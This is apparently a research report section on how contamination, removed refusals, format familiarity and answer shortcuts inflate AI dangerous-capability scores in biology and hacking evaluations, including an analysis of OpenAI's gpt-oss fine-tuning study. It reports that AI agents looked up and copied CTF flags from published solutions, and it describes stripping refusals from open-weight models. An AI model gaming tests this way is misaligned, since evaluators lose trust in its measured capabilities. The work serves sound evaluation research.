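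Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave all the models the same clean training, either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The contaminated models again scored higher than the uncontaminated ones, by between 2 and 4 points in almost every case. The researchers' error estimates don't cover chance differences between training runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. When a model is fine-tuned to measure dangerous capabilities, a test beforehand could miss the effect of old contamination. If clean training then brings that effect back, the higher score looks like successful elicitation.

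The type of training also made a difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had a larger advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. The HumanEval result is better evidence for this than the GSMPlus result, because remembering a GSM8K problem may help a model solve an altered version of it.

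### When reinforcement learning brings back remembered answers

In 2025, researchers reported that Qwen2.5 models got better at math even when training rewarded their answers at random. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed this to contamination. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none.

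Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen before. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, but not reliably with random ones. Their explanation is that the training algorithm limits how far each update can move a word's probability, and under random rewards this limit favors words to which the model already assigns a high probability. If the model has memorized a solution, these are the words in that solution. Consistent with this account, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that during such training, a contaminated model became better at predicting the answers to test questions even as it became worse at predicting the questions themselves.

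Contamination doesn't explain every such gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its development, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one experiment, a later version gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, while an earlier version trained on the same answers and rewards gained only 2.9. Results varied widely, and the later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 57%. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't use reliably. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a related mechanism, in which training mainly raises the probability of the answers the model was already most likely to give.

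A hidden skill counts toward attainable capability and a remembered answer does not, but both can produce the same increase in the score.

### Measurements on hacking tests

The most direct evidence on hacking comes from comparing old CTFs with new ones. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 challenges from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, many of which have published solutions. The models solved 14.4% of these challenges on average, compared with 6.3% in five competitions that were still running in 2025.

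Contamination may explain much of this gap, but so may a difference in difficulty. The two groups had broadly comparable ratings on CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, but those ratings apply to whole competitions, not individual challenges. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the two causes.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the test on the old challenges, this time telling the models to rely only on reasoning and use no prior knowledge of the challenge. Two models together solved 35 of 360 attempted challenges (9.7%), down from 49 (13.6%). The researchers take this as a sign that much of the original success came from contamination. The evidence is weak, though, because a difference of 14 challenges could partly be chance and the instruction may have kept the models from using legitimate knowledge. It may also have failed to stop them from using remembered solutions.

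Looking up answers during the test had a larger effect. When Lee and colleagues gave one of their hacking systems a web search tool, its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 71 attempts in its logs to copy a flag or use a published solution.

Newer models seem to recite flags from memory only rarely. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, on 240 public challenges in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* The models found 1,056 flags, of which 127 first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a tool's output. Human reviewers judged that the models had recalled only 9 of these 127 from training and had worked out most of the others.

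Nine flags are less than 1% of the total, but contamination could have helped with many more. If a model has memorized from a published solution which weakness to attack, and carries out the attack, the record looks the same as if it had found the weakness itself. The figure is best read as a lower limit on the effect of contamination.

Training on published solutions can raise CTF scores considerably. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gained 13.1 points across three CTF benchmarks after fine-tuning on competition write-ups. Such gains may partly reflect familiarity with the format when the training and test challenges come from overlapping competitions, according to the survey. But the 13.1-point gain can't be treated as inflation, because an attacker could train on the same write-ups.

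### What carries over to biology

No published experiment appears to have deliberately leaked items from a test of biological-threat knowledge and measured the effect. The nearest result comes from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, and one of six tests Wang and colleagues used. Including half of its questions in supervised fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's score from 40.3% to 49.6% and the Llama model's from 39.2% to 42.8%. After further reinforcement learning on clean questions, the contaminated Qwen model scored 4.3 points higher than the clean one, and the contaminated Llama model 11.1 points higher. These differences range from 3.6 to 11.1 points, so they support an effect of several points but vary too much to give a precise correction.

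WMDP-Bio has the same multiple-choice format, so leaking its questions would probably have a similar kind of effect. The experiments are less informative about its "forget" corpus because none of them measured the effect of training on the papers behind a test's questions.

Overlap could raise a larger model's score by more or less than a smaller model's. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, and Kocyigit and Yildirim found that supervised fine-tuning revealed more contamination in larger models. But a strong model may already answer most of the leaked questions correctly, which leaves less room for its score to rise.

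Ten copies of a test scattered through pretraining made little difference to accuracy. But specialist fine-tuning datasets are small, and evaluators may train on them for several passes. If test questions get into such a dataset, the gains of 10 to 36 points that Dekoninck and colleagues measured on leaked items are a better guide than the pretraining result.

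## Can a score rise after fine-tuning without leaked items or new knowledge?

A model's score can rise after fine-tuning even if the training data contain no test items and teach the model nothing about the subject. The model may have stopped refusing questions, become used to the test's format, or learned to spot correct answers from superficial cues. An evaluator who overlooks these causes may take the higher score as evidence of a leak or of a more dangerous model.

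### Refusals

A refusal usually earns no points, so a model can score badly on questions it could have answered correctly. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers half of the other 60 correctly, which gives it a score of 30%. If fine-tuning stops the refusals and the refused questions are as hard as the rest, the score rises to 50% even though the model has gained no knowledge of the subject.

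For an open-weight model, this gain belongs in the estimate of attainable capability, because almost any attacker can remove refusals. OpenAI likewise says in its model card that risk testing should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. An attacker may not even have to make these changes. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) reports almost no guardrails on "abliterated" open-weight models, which are copies that someone has already edited to stop them refusing.

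The evaluator still needs to know how much of a gain comes from lost refusals, because contamination can explain only the rest. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement in their fine-tuned gpt-oss partly to lost refusals and partly to greater biological capability. They also trained a version only to stop refusing. The difference between this version and the released one shows the effect of refusals, and any further gain in the fully trained version comes from the other training, the added tools or contamination. Only one of their four main biology tests drew many refusals, a set of long-form questions on which the released model scored zero, so lost refusals can't explain much of the gain on the other three.

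Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. *BioTIER* (2026) measured how often 52 models refused high-risk biology prompts. The rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused 41.1%. On sensitive questions, a model could therefore rank lower partly because it refuses more of them. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American closed models in 2026, it switched off the closed models' external safeguards to reduce refusals.

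### Familiarity with the format

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must compare the options, link the best one to a letter and give that letter in a form the grading program can read. A model can fail at these steps even if it knows the answer. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) followed OLMo 7B through its training and found that the format of a test affected when an ability became visible. Early in training, the model did better at analogies when it only had to choose between answers than when it had to produce one.

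Fine-tuning on a few examples of a task may be enough to raise a model's score on it. Li and Flanigan searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models built on LLaMA, for examples of the tasks in 16 tests. The fine-tuned model did better than LLaMA in all five cases where they found more than one example, including one with only four. Where they found none, it did better in only 4 of 18 cases. The comparison is rough because both models also trained on many other instructions.

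If the model already knew the answers and fine-tuning only helped it give them in the right form, the gain should count toward the estimate of attainable capability.

An evaluator can measure the effect of format by training a model on questions about other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues did this to check a comparison in which their filtered models, trained on text without the biological material, did worse on WMDP-Bio than their unfiltered model. They suspected that the filter might also have removed multiple-choice examples, which would have left the filtered models less used to the format.

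The researchers therefore trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on 98,764 general multiple-choice documents, after removing any that matched their list of biology terms. On a version of WMDP-Bio with 868 questions, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them stayed just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format didn't explain it. Both gains are only slightly larger than the standard error of a score on 868 questions, which is about 1.7 points.

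Other models could gain much more from the same practice. O'Brien and colleagues had included 8.4 billion tokens of instruction data, with many multiple-choice formats, in the last phase of pretraining. They think this is why further practice added so little.

### Shortcuts in WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues arrived at the 868 questions by trying to remove those that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as choosing the longest option, which scores 46% on the full test. To find them, they showed three models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before the benchmark was published, so that model probably hadn't memorized the answers.

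The chromatography question shows how this can happen. Its correct option, "The ink will dissolve and travel up the paper along with the sample", is the longest and most specific of the four. A model could choose it for that reason alone, which would be a pure shortcut. It could also guess the question's topic from the words "ink", "paper" and "sample" and then use what it knows about chromatography, which would be only partly a shortcut.

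All three models chose the correct answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been correct on only about 179, so the models must have relied largely on the same cues or knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, leaving 868. They also made a version without answer options. The table gives the results for some of their own models and two other open-weight models.

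| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 removed | 868 kept | Version without options |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 38.1% |

The unfiltered model scored 30 points higher on the removed questions than on the others, but shortcuts alone do not explain the gap. Filtering biology text out of pretraining lowered accuracy on the removed questions by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 points on the questions that remained. It would have made little difference to the removed questions if they had depended only on test-taking tricks. Many of them probably test knowledge too, perhaps of easier or better-known facts.

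Some of the remaining 868 questions also have shortcuts. Subtracting the 405 from Llama 3.3's total correct answers shows that it still chose the right answer on about a third of the 868 without seeing the question.

An estimate of attainable capability should exclude gains from shortcuts, because an attacker's problems aren't multiple-choice. If fine-tuning taught the model the shortcut, the gain doesn't reflect added capability. If the model already used the shortcut before fine-tuning, both scores are too high, but the increase between them may be accurate.

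### A test without answer options

In the version without options, called a cloze test, the model never sees the four answers side by side. O'Brien and colleagues ran the model once for each answer and measured how probable it found that answer as a continuation of the question. For an answer *a* made up of *n* tokens, the calculation is

**score(*a*) = (1/*n*) × [log p(*a*₁ | question) + log p(*a*₂ | question, *a*₁) + … + log p(*a*ₙ | question, *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁)].**

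The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Each extra token lowers the total, so without the division by *n*, long answers would be at a disadvantage. In the chromatography example, the model would have to give the sentence about dissolving ink a higher score than "The paper will tear", with each scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with the answer "Both A and C", leaving 1,076.

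The filtered models scored close to chance on this version, though they scored about 34% on the 868 multiple-choice questions. Their remaining advantage over chance on multiple choice may therefore have come mostly from comparing the options.

One of the attacks in the study supports this. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a change to a model's internal activity that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied that change during the test. The attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version but not on the cloze version. They suspect it found general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which is plausible because 32 questions can teach a model very little biology.

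Cloze scores can underestimate a model's worst-case capability. A model may have learned a fact but assign low probability to the test's wording of it, and it can't use partial knowledge to rule out wrong options. Shortcuts therefore don't explain all of Llama 3.1 8B's drop from 72.4% to 46.3%. The two versions are most useful together, because if fine-tuning raises both scores, the model has probably gained usable knowledge, whereas a gain on multiple choice alone is more likely to come from format or shortcuts.

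### Higher scores from false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make their filtered models more resistant to attack by teaching them false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the WMDP-Bio forget corpus, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one that altered the papers radically and filled them with references to high-school cell biology. They mixed the false papers into the last phase of pretraining.

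Training on the false papers seemed to slow the models' learning slightly when an attacker later fine-tuned them on the real ones. But it often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of biological-threat knowledge, which surprised the researchers.

Their tentative explanation is that text with the vocabulary and style of biology made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the tests. The models may also have learned a few facts from true statements that survived the rewriting. Either way, a higher score after training on biology papers doesn't prove that a model has learned what the papers say. An evaluator could train a second copy of the model on scrambled or falsified papers of the same length and style, then count only the first copy's extra gain over the second as evidence of learning.

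### Giving every model the same training

Familiarity with a test's format also affects comparisons between models, which release rules like DeepSeek's depend on. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that developers increasingly prepare models for the kinds of tasks that appear in benchmarks, for example by adding instruction data to pretraining. They call this "training on the test task" and consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable, unlike training on test items. But it can make a better-prepared model look more capable than an equally capable one.

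They tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, then fitted this formula to the scores:

**accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + random error.**

Here *r* is the accuracy of random guessing and *C* is the computation used in pretraining. Once log *C* reaches *c*, scores rise above chance at a rate given by α. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

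Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same training for each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by only about half a point on each test, which could easily be chance.

The newer models might have done better at first because they had trained on leaked test items. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Evaluators usually score these tests without showing the options, and newer and older models did about equally well that way. When the researchers showed the options with letters, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple choice is the better explanation. On MMLU, hiding the options cut the newer models'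 lead from about 7 points to less than 1.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because models trained on 600,000 math problems learn mathematics as well as a format. Their equal scores after training don't show that they were equally good at mathematics beforehand.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training set, chose the best version using separate validation items, and tested that version. They describe the result as the model's "potential", as opposed to its performance as released.

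After this training, different benchmarks ranked the models more similarly. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank all models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put two models in the same order roughly 88% of the time, up from 76%. The researchers had excluded six benchmarks with anomalies, such as fine-tuning that failed to help more than a fifth of the models, so the result may not hold for tests that are hard to train for.

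### A variant without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute affects the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports that one small math model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four sources supplied its 1,000 fine-tuning examples. The paper proposes a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practices on this question by reinforcement learning, then on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It answers each test question 32 times, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often.

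Gemma 3 1B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model, practiced on the patient cases from a test of clinical diagnosis. Apart from one worked example, they trained without the correct diagnoses. Gemma's score on the test rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma's rose from 69.4% to 86%. Several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning led the original model by 27 points on average. Almost all of this lead disappeared once every model had the same practice, though a version trained on worked answers from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

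Some of the original Qwen model's improvement could be recall. One of the tests was MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues had found that the model could complete many of that test's problems from memory. Rewarding the most common answer could make such recall more frequent.

This training could also strengthen a shortcut. If a model tends to pick the longest option, that option will often be its most common answer, and training will reward it. In an extreme case of this kind of failure, a small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers on the clinical test when Wang and Heckel skipped the first step.

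Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, to check that the method did not merely fit models to particular questions. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves. This doesn't rule out shortcuts, because both halves have the same format and come from the same source. The method also compromises a withheld test set, because the model trains on its questions, unless the evaluator sets some of them aside. It isn't suited to writing code, where the most common answer is a poor guide to the correct one. Wang and Heckel have not yet extended it to tasks that require a series of actions, such as CTFs.

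### Equal training and the worst case

Giving every model the same training before a test can keep an evaluator from underestimating a model that is unused to the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models began to score above chance on MMLU at roughly the size of Pythia 6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters. After practice on 64,000 examples, they began to do so at roughly 410 million parameters. A chance-level score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, especially if it has had little practice with the format.

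But every model has to receive the same training, which may suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used an inexpensive form of fine-tuning and acknowledge that it may not have fully adapted the models. An attacker can tailor the training to one model and, with enough money, could use more data and computation, try many settings and add tools. Scores after equal training would then fall short of what such an attacker could achieve, by an amount that may differ from model to model.

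Training models equally doesn't remove inflation either. Suppose two models would score 50% and 45% without shortcuts, and the same practice teaches both models shortcuts that add 4 points. They now score 54% and 49%. The difference between them is still correct, but a developer that withholds any model scoring 52% or more would withhold the first one only because of the shortcuts.

Comparing a model with other models and estimating how dangerous it could become require different kinds of training. To compare models, an evaluator should give them all the same training. To estimate the worst case, the evaluator should train the model as far as the specified attacker could, then check the gain on a test where the same shortcuts don't help.

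Unequal preparation can bias a release decision in either direction. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models in their comparison, and acknowledge that this underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. It made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over existing models than it was, an error on the side of caution. A developer that fine-tuned only the existing models would make the opposite error, and could conclude that its own model added no danger when it did.

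## What did OpenAI's gpt-oss study train on, and what did it test on?

In August 2025, OpenAI published a study of how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained one version of the model for biology and another for hacking. Some of the training material was written by the same people as the tests or came from the same kind of source. The researchers took precautions against part of this overlap, and the models' scores at successive stages of training give a rough idea of how much the rest could have affected the results.

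Both versions began as a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b. During pretraining, OpenAI had filtered out text on hazardous biosecurity topics and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, using the same tools OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. They trained the biology version to answer questions using a web browser. The hacking version had a browser, a command line and standard security tools.

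OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of o3, one of its own closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High capability in both fields, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored lower than o3 was probably below High too.

### Biology data and tests

Wallace and colleagues' biology training data included the biology questions from GPQA, the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, and BioLP-bench, which measures how well a model understands laboratory protocols. It also included Cloning Scenarios, one part of LAB-Bench, a collection of tests for biology research. Because the new model was trained on these public benchmark questions, they could no longer be used to test it.

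Other material came from inside OpenAI, including multiple-choice chemistry questions, a biology translation set, and tacit-knowledge questions that OpenAI made with the biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. Wallace and colleagues also had o3 put errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. They added browsing tasks from OpenAI's Deep Research tool and examples on which they rewarded the model for not refusing.

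OpenAI used four main tests. One was a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, and another, Gryphon Free Response, required long answers about biological threats. Gryphon helped write both. In ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the model had to work out what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. SecureBio provided four more tests, on pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge.

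The table pairs training material with the tests it most resembles.

| Training material | Test | What they may share | Precaution reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench Cloning Scenarios | ProtocolQA, also part of LAB-Bench | Authors and style | None specific to this pair |
| Published protocols with errors added by o3 | ProtocolQA | The task and possibly the source protocols | A second test with unpublished protocols |
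| Published protocols with errors added by o3 | TroubleshootingBench | The task | Test protocols not available online |
| BioLP-bench | ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench | The subject | The same second test |
| Gryphon tacit-knowledge set | Gryphon multiple-choice test | Authors, and possibly experts or facts | Test never published |
| WMDP biology questions | SecureBio's tests | An organization that helped write both, and the subject | Virology questions held out |

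The two Gryphon sets could have more in common than their subject. In its system card for the earlier model o1, OpenAI described 50 open-ended tacit-knowledge questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists, whom Gryphon had found, had met in their own experiments. The set has almost the same name as the one in the gpt-oss training data, so it is probably the same set or an earlier version.

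OpenAI calls the multiple-choice test uncontaminated because it created the questions privately with Gryphon and never published them. This should keep the questions out of web text used for pretraining, but it doesn't show that they are independent of the fine-tuning data, since the same expert could have described the same laboratory mishap for both. Wallace and colleagues do not report comparing the two sets.

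Each of ProtocolQA's 108 questions presents a commonly published protocol with a serious mistake added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. A harmless equivalent would be chromatography instructions that place the dye below the water line, with a note that the strip came out blank. The original ProtocolQA was multiple-choice, but OpenAI removed the options and had a language model grade short answers, so a model can't use shortcuts such as choosing the longest option.

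OpenAI used o3 to put errors into protocols for gpt-oss's training data, and some of these may be the same protocols that ProtocolQA's questions are based on. Wallace and colleagues do not report removing ProtocolQA's source protocols from this data.

### Two requests from outside reviewers

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods before release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

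METR made 17 recommendations and paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline. A model's ProtocolQA result therefore seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would rate the model High. METR asked for fine-tuning data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with errors from o3.

METR also asked for more checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also confirmed that gpt-oss never refused the test's questions, and built a similar test without contamination, called TroubleshootingBench.

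For TroubleshootingBench, PhD scientists wrote out protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that were not online. If a protocol was based on a publication, the scientist had to change at least several steps. The scientists then introduced realistic errors, such as preparing a tissue sample badly, and described what would happen. They submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52, with three questions each. For the comparison with human experts, OpenAI had 12 other PhD scientists answer one question per protocol.

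The requested training data addressed the risk of underestimating what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. If the model had never practiced finding mistakes in protocols, it could have scored low on ProtocolQA only because it lacked practice that an attacker could supply. But practice so close to the test could also inflate the score, and the new test was a way to check for this.

TroubleshootingBench puts more weight on hands-on skill than ProtocolQA does, so it is an imperfect check on ProtocolQA. A gain on ProtocolQA alone could mean that the model had learned to correct errors in textbook procedures but not mistakes people make at the bench. Wallace and colleagues did not report scores for a version trained on everything except the faulty protocols, which would have shown how much those protocols improved the model's score on each test.

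### Biology results

Wallace and colleagues say that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The table shows scores at each stage, in percent, taken from a machine-written summary of the conference version of their paper. These scores may contain small errors, because another figure in the summary contradicts the paper's text.

| Version of gpt-oss | Tacit knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
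|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Browser added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |

Removing refusals produced the largest change, raising the score on Gryphon Free Response from zero to 62.5%. Giving the model a browser added about 8 points on tacit knowledge. Both gains count toward attainable capability, because an attacker can also remove refusals and add a browser.

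The specialist biology data added only 0.3 to 4.6 points. Any score inflation from that data was probably no larger than these gains, unless chance or some harmful side effect of the training masked part of it. The smallest gain was on the Gryphon multiple-choice test, even though the training data included tacit-knowledge questions made with Gryphon.

ProtocolQA rose by 2.6 points in this last stage and TroubleshootingBench by 1.1. Overlap may have slightly inflated the ProtocolQA gain, but the tests are too small to tell. If a model answers each question once and each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score near 25% is about 4 points on 108 questions and 6 points on 52. Comparing two versions on the same questions and averaging over repeated attempts reduces the error, but a 1.5-point difference between the gains is still very weak evidence of inflation.

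According to the same summary, adding the biology data raised the average score on OpenAI's four tests by about 2 points but lowered the average on SecureBio's four tests by about 1. This is what we would expect if the data prepared the model better for OpenAI's own tests than for biology in general. However, the effect is small and could also be chance.

The final model scored below the expert baseline on both protocol tests. For ProtocolQA, the baseline was the median score of 19 PhD scientists, 42%. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI used the 80th percentile score of its 12 experts, 36.4%. The model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge but lower on the other three tests. Wallace and colleagues report that on SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

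### Separating the hacking challenges

For hacking, the team collected public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from competitions such as CSAW, SEKAI and Google CTF. OpenAI's in-house expert rated their difficulty as high-school, collegiate or professional, though some remained uncategorized.

| Challenges | Use in the study | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 264 high-school, collegiate and uncategorized CTFs | Training | Scores on them would partly reflect memory |
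| Cybench, a public collection, without challenges found in the other sets | Deciding when to stop training | Its score may favor the chosen version |
| Professional CTFs | Final test | Shared competitions or authors, and public solutions |
| Five simulated computer networks | Final test | Shared attack techniques |

Wallace and colleagues left out the trained model's scores on high-school and collegiate challenges because it had trained on them. They also removed a few challenges from Cybench that appeared in their other sets. They used the Cybench score to decide when to stop training, and that score could have reflected memory if training challenges had stayed in. Keeping any of the professional challenges, which formed the final test, would also have let that test influence the choice of model.

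Splitting challenges by difficulty can still put challenges from the same competition in both the training and test sets. An easy challenge could go into training and a hard one by the same author into the test, so the model could benefit from having learned that author's habits. Wallace and colleagues do not report whether they kept all of each competition's challenges in the same set.

The professional challenges are also public, and gpt-oss has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. Its pretraining data may therefore contain published solutions to some of them. Those solutions could inflate the scores of both the original and the fine-tuned model, so comparing the two might not reveal the contamination.

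### Keeping published solutions out of the browser

To keep the model from looking up answers, the researchers used o3 with a browser to list sites that contained a solution or the source code for a challenge. They repeated the search a few times to find sites they had missed, then blocked every site on the list.

Wallace and colleagues added a second filter that blocked individual pages containing the challenge's correct flag or its name, except where the name was a common security term. They saw no case of the model using the browser to cheat.

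The page filter should catch a solution on a site that o3 missed if the solution includes the challenge's name or flag. A solution with neither could still get through, for instance if its author renamed the challenge and left out the flag. Neither filter affects solutions that the model remembers from training.

Blocking a large code-sharing site because it hosts one solution would also remove software documentation and security tools that an attacker could legitimately use. This probably had little effect on the study, because the trained model rarely used the browser. It did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, according to a language model that reviewed the records, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. The blocks may be part of the reason browsing helped so rarely.

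OpenAI used similar blocks in biology. For ProtocolQA, it blocked protocols.io, a site where researchers share laboratory procedures, so the model could not compare the faulty protocol with the original. For both ProtocolQA and the virology test, OpenAI also used an automatic classifier to look for cheating in the browsing records, and people reviewed every case it flagged.

### Hacking results

Training appeared to improve the score on professional CTFs slightly, but the new score was within the confidence interval of the original model's score. The trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3. Each score is an estimate of how often a model solves a challenge at least once in 12 attempts, based on 16 attempts per challenge.

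Wallace and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each challenge, so the intervals account for luck in those attempts but not for which challenges happened to be in the test. The paper also calls them 95% intervals, although it describes cutting off 5% at each end, which would leave 90%. The uncertainty about the model's performance on professional CTFs in general is therefore greater than the chart suggests.

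Removing refusals and providing a browser, the two changes that helped most in biology, had little effect on the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, and it rarely benefited from the browser. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as running slow commands until time ran out, misreading tool output or giving up too early. gpt-oss had already trained extensively on multistep tasks, which may be why training on 264 more challenges changed so little.

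Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model. Separately, they had gpt-oss propose several actions at each step and choose the best. None of their additional methods raised the score by more than 4 points.

Letting the model retry more often could help an attacker more. They estimated the benefit with the formula

**success rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, with *m* = *k*ᵅ.**

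Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. If every attempt were independent, α would be 1. A smaller α means the model tends to fail the same challenges repeatedly, so extra attempts help less. Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system could reveal the attacker.

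On the simulated networks, the model had to combine several attacks to reach a goal. OpenAI rated four of the five networks easy and one medium. Every model scored 0% without help. OpenAI ran 30 trials on each network, 150 in all. If the trials were independent and equally likely to succeed, zero successes would make a true success rate above about 2% unlikely.

Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", but OpenAI's model card states that no model solved any network even with hints. The 0% without hints is the more important result. Contamination can't explain it, but inadequate tools or training could, if an attacker with better ones would have succeeded.

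### Objections to the study's conclusion

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of existing open models, but would not substantially advance it. They found that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field. If gpt-oss's own scores were inflated, its true scores would be even lower, which would make this conclusion more cautious. The more serious worry is that an attacker could get more out of the model than OpenAI did.

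OpenAI acknowledges several reasons its fine-tuned model may have been less capable than one an attacker could produce. The small training set covered some skills poorly. For example, it included many cryptography challenges but no real attacks on previously unknown software flaws. The model also had only basic tools, whereas other researchers have improved performance by dividing work among several programs. An attacker might also teach the model some of the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

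Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had trained without the same reduction in biology data, to see whether the missing data mattered. After similar training to stop refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. This is weak evidence that an attacker would gain little by restoring the data, since other differences between the models may offset its effect. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if an attacker trained gpt-oss on the most relevant of the missing documents.

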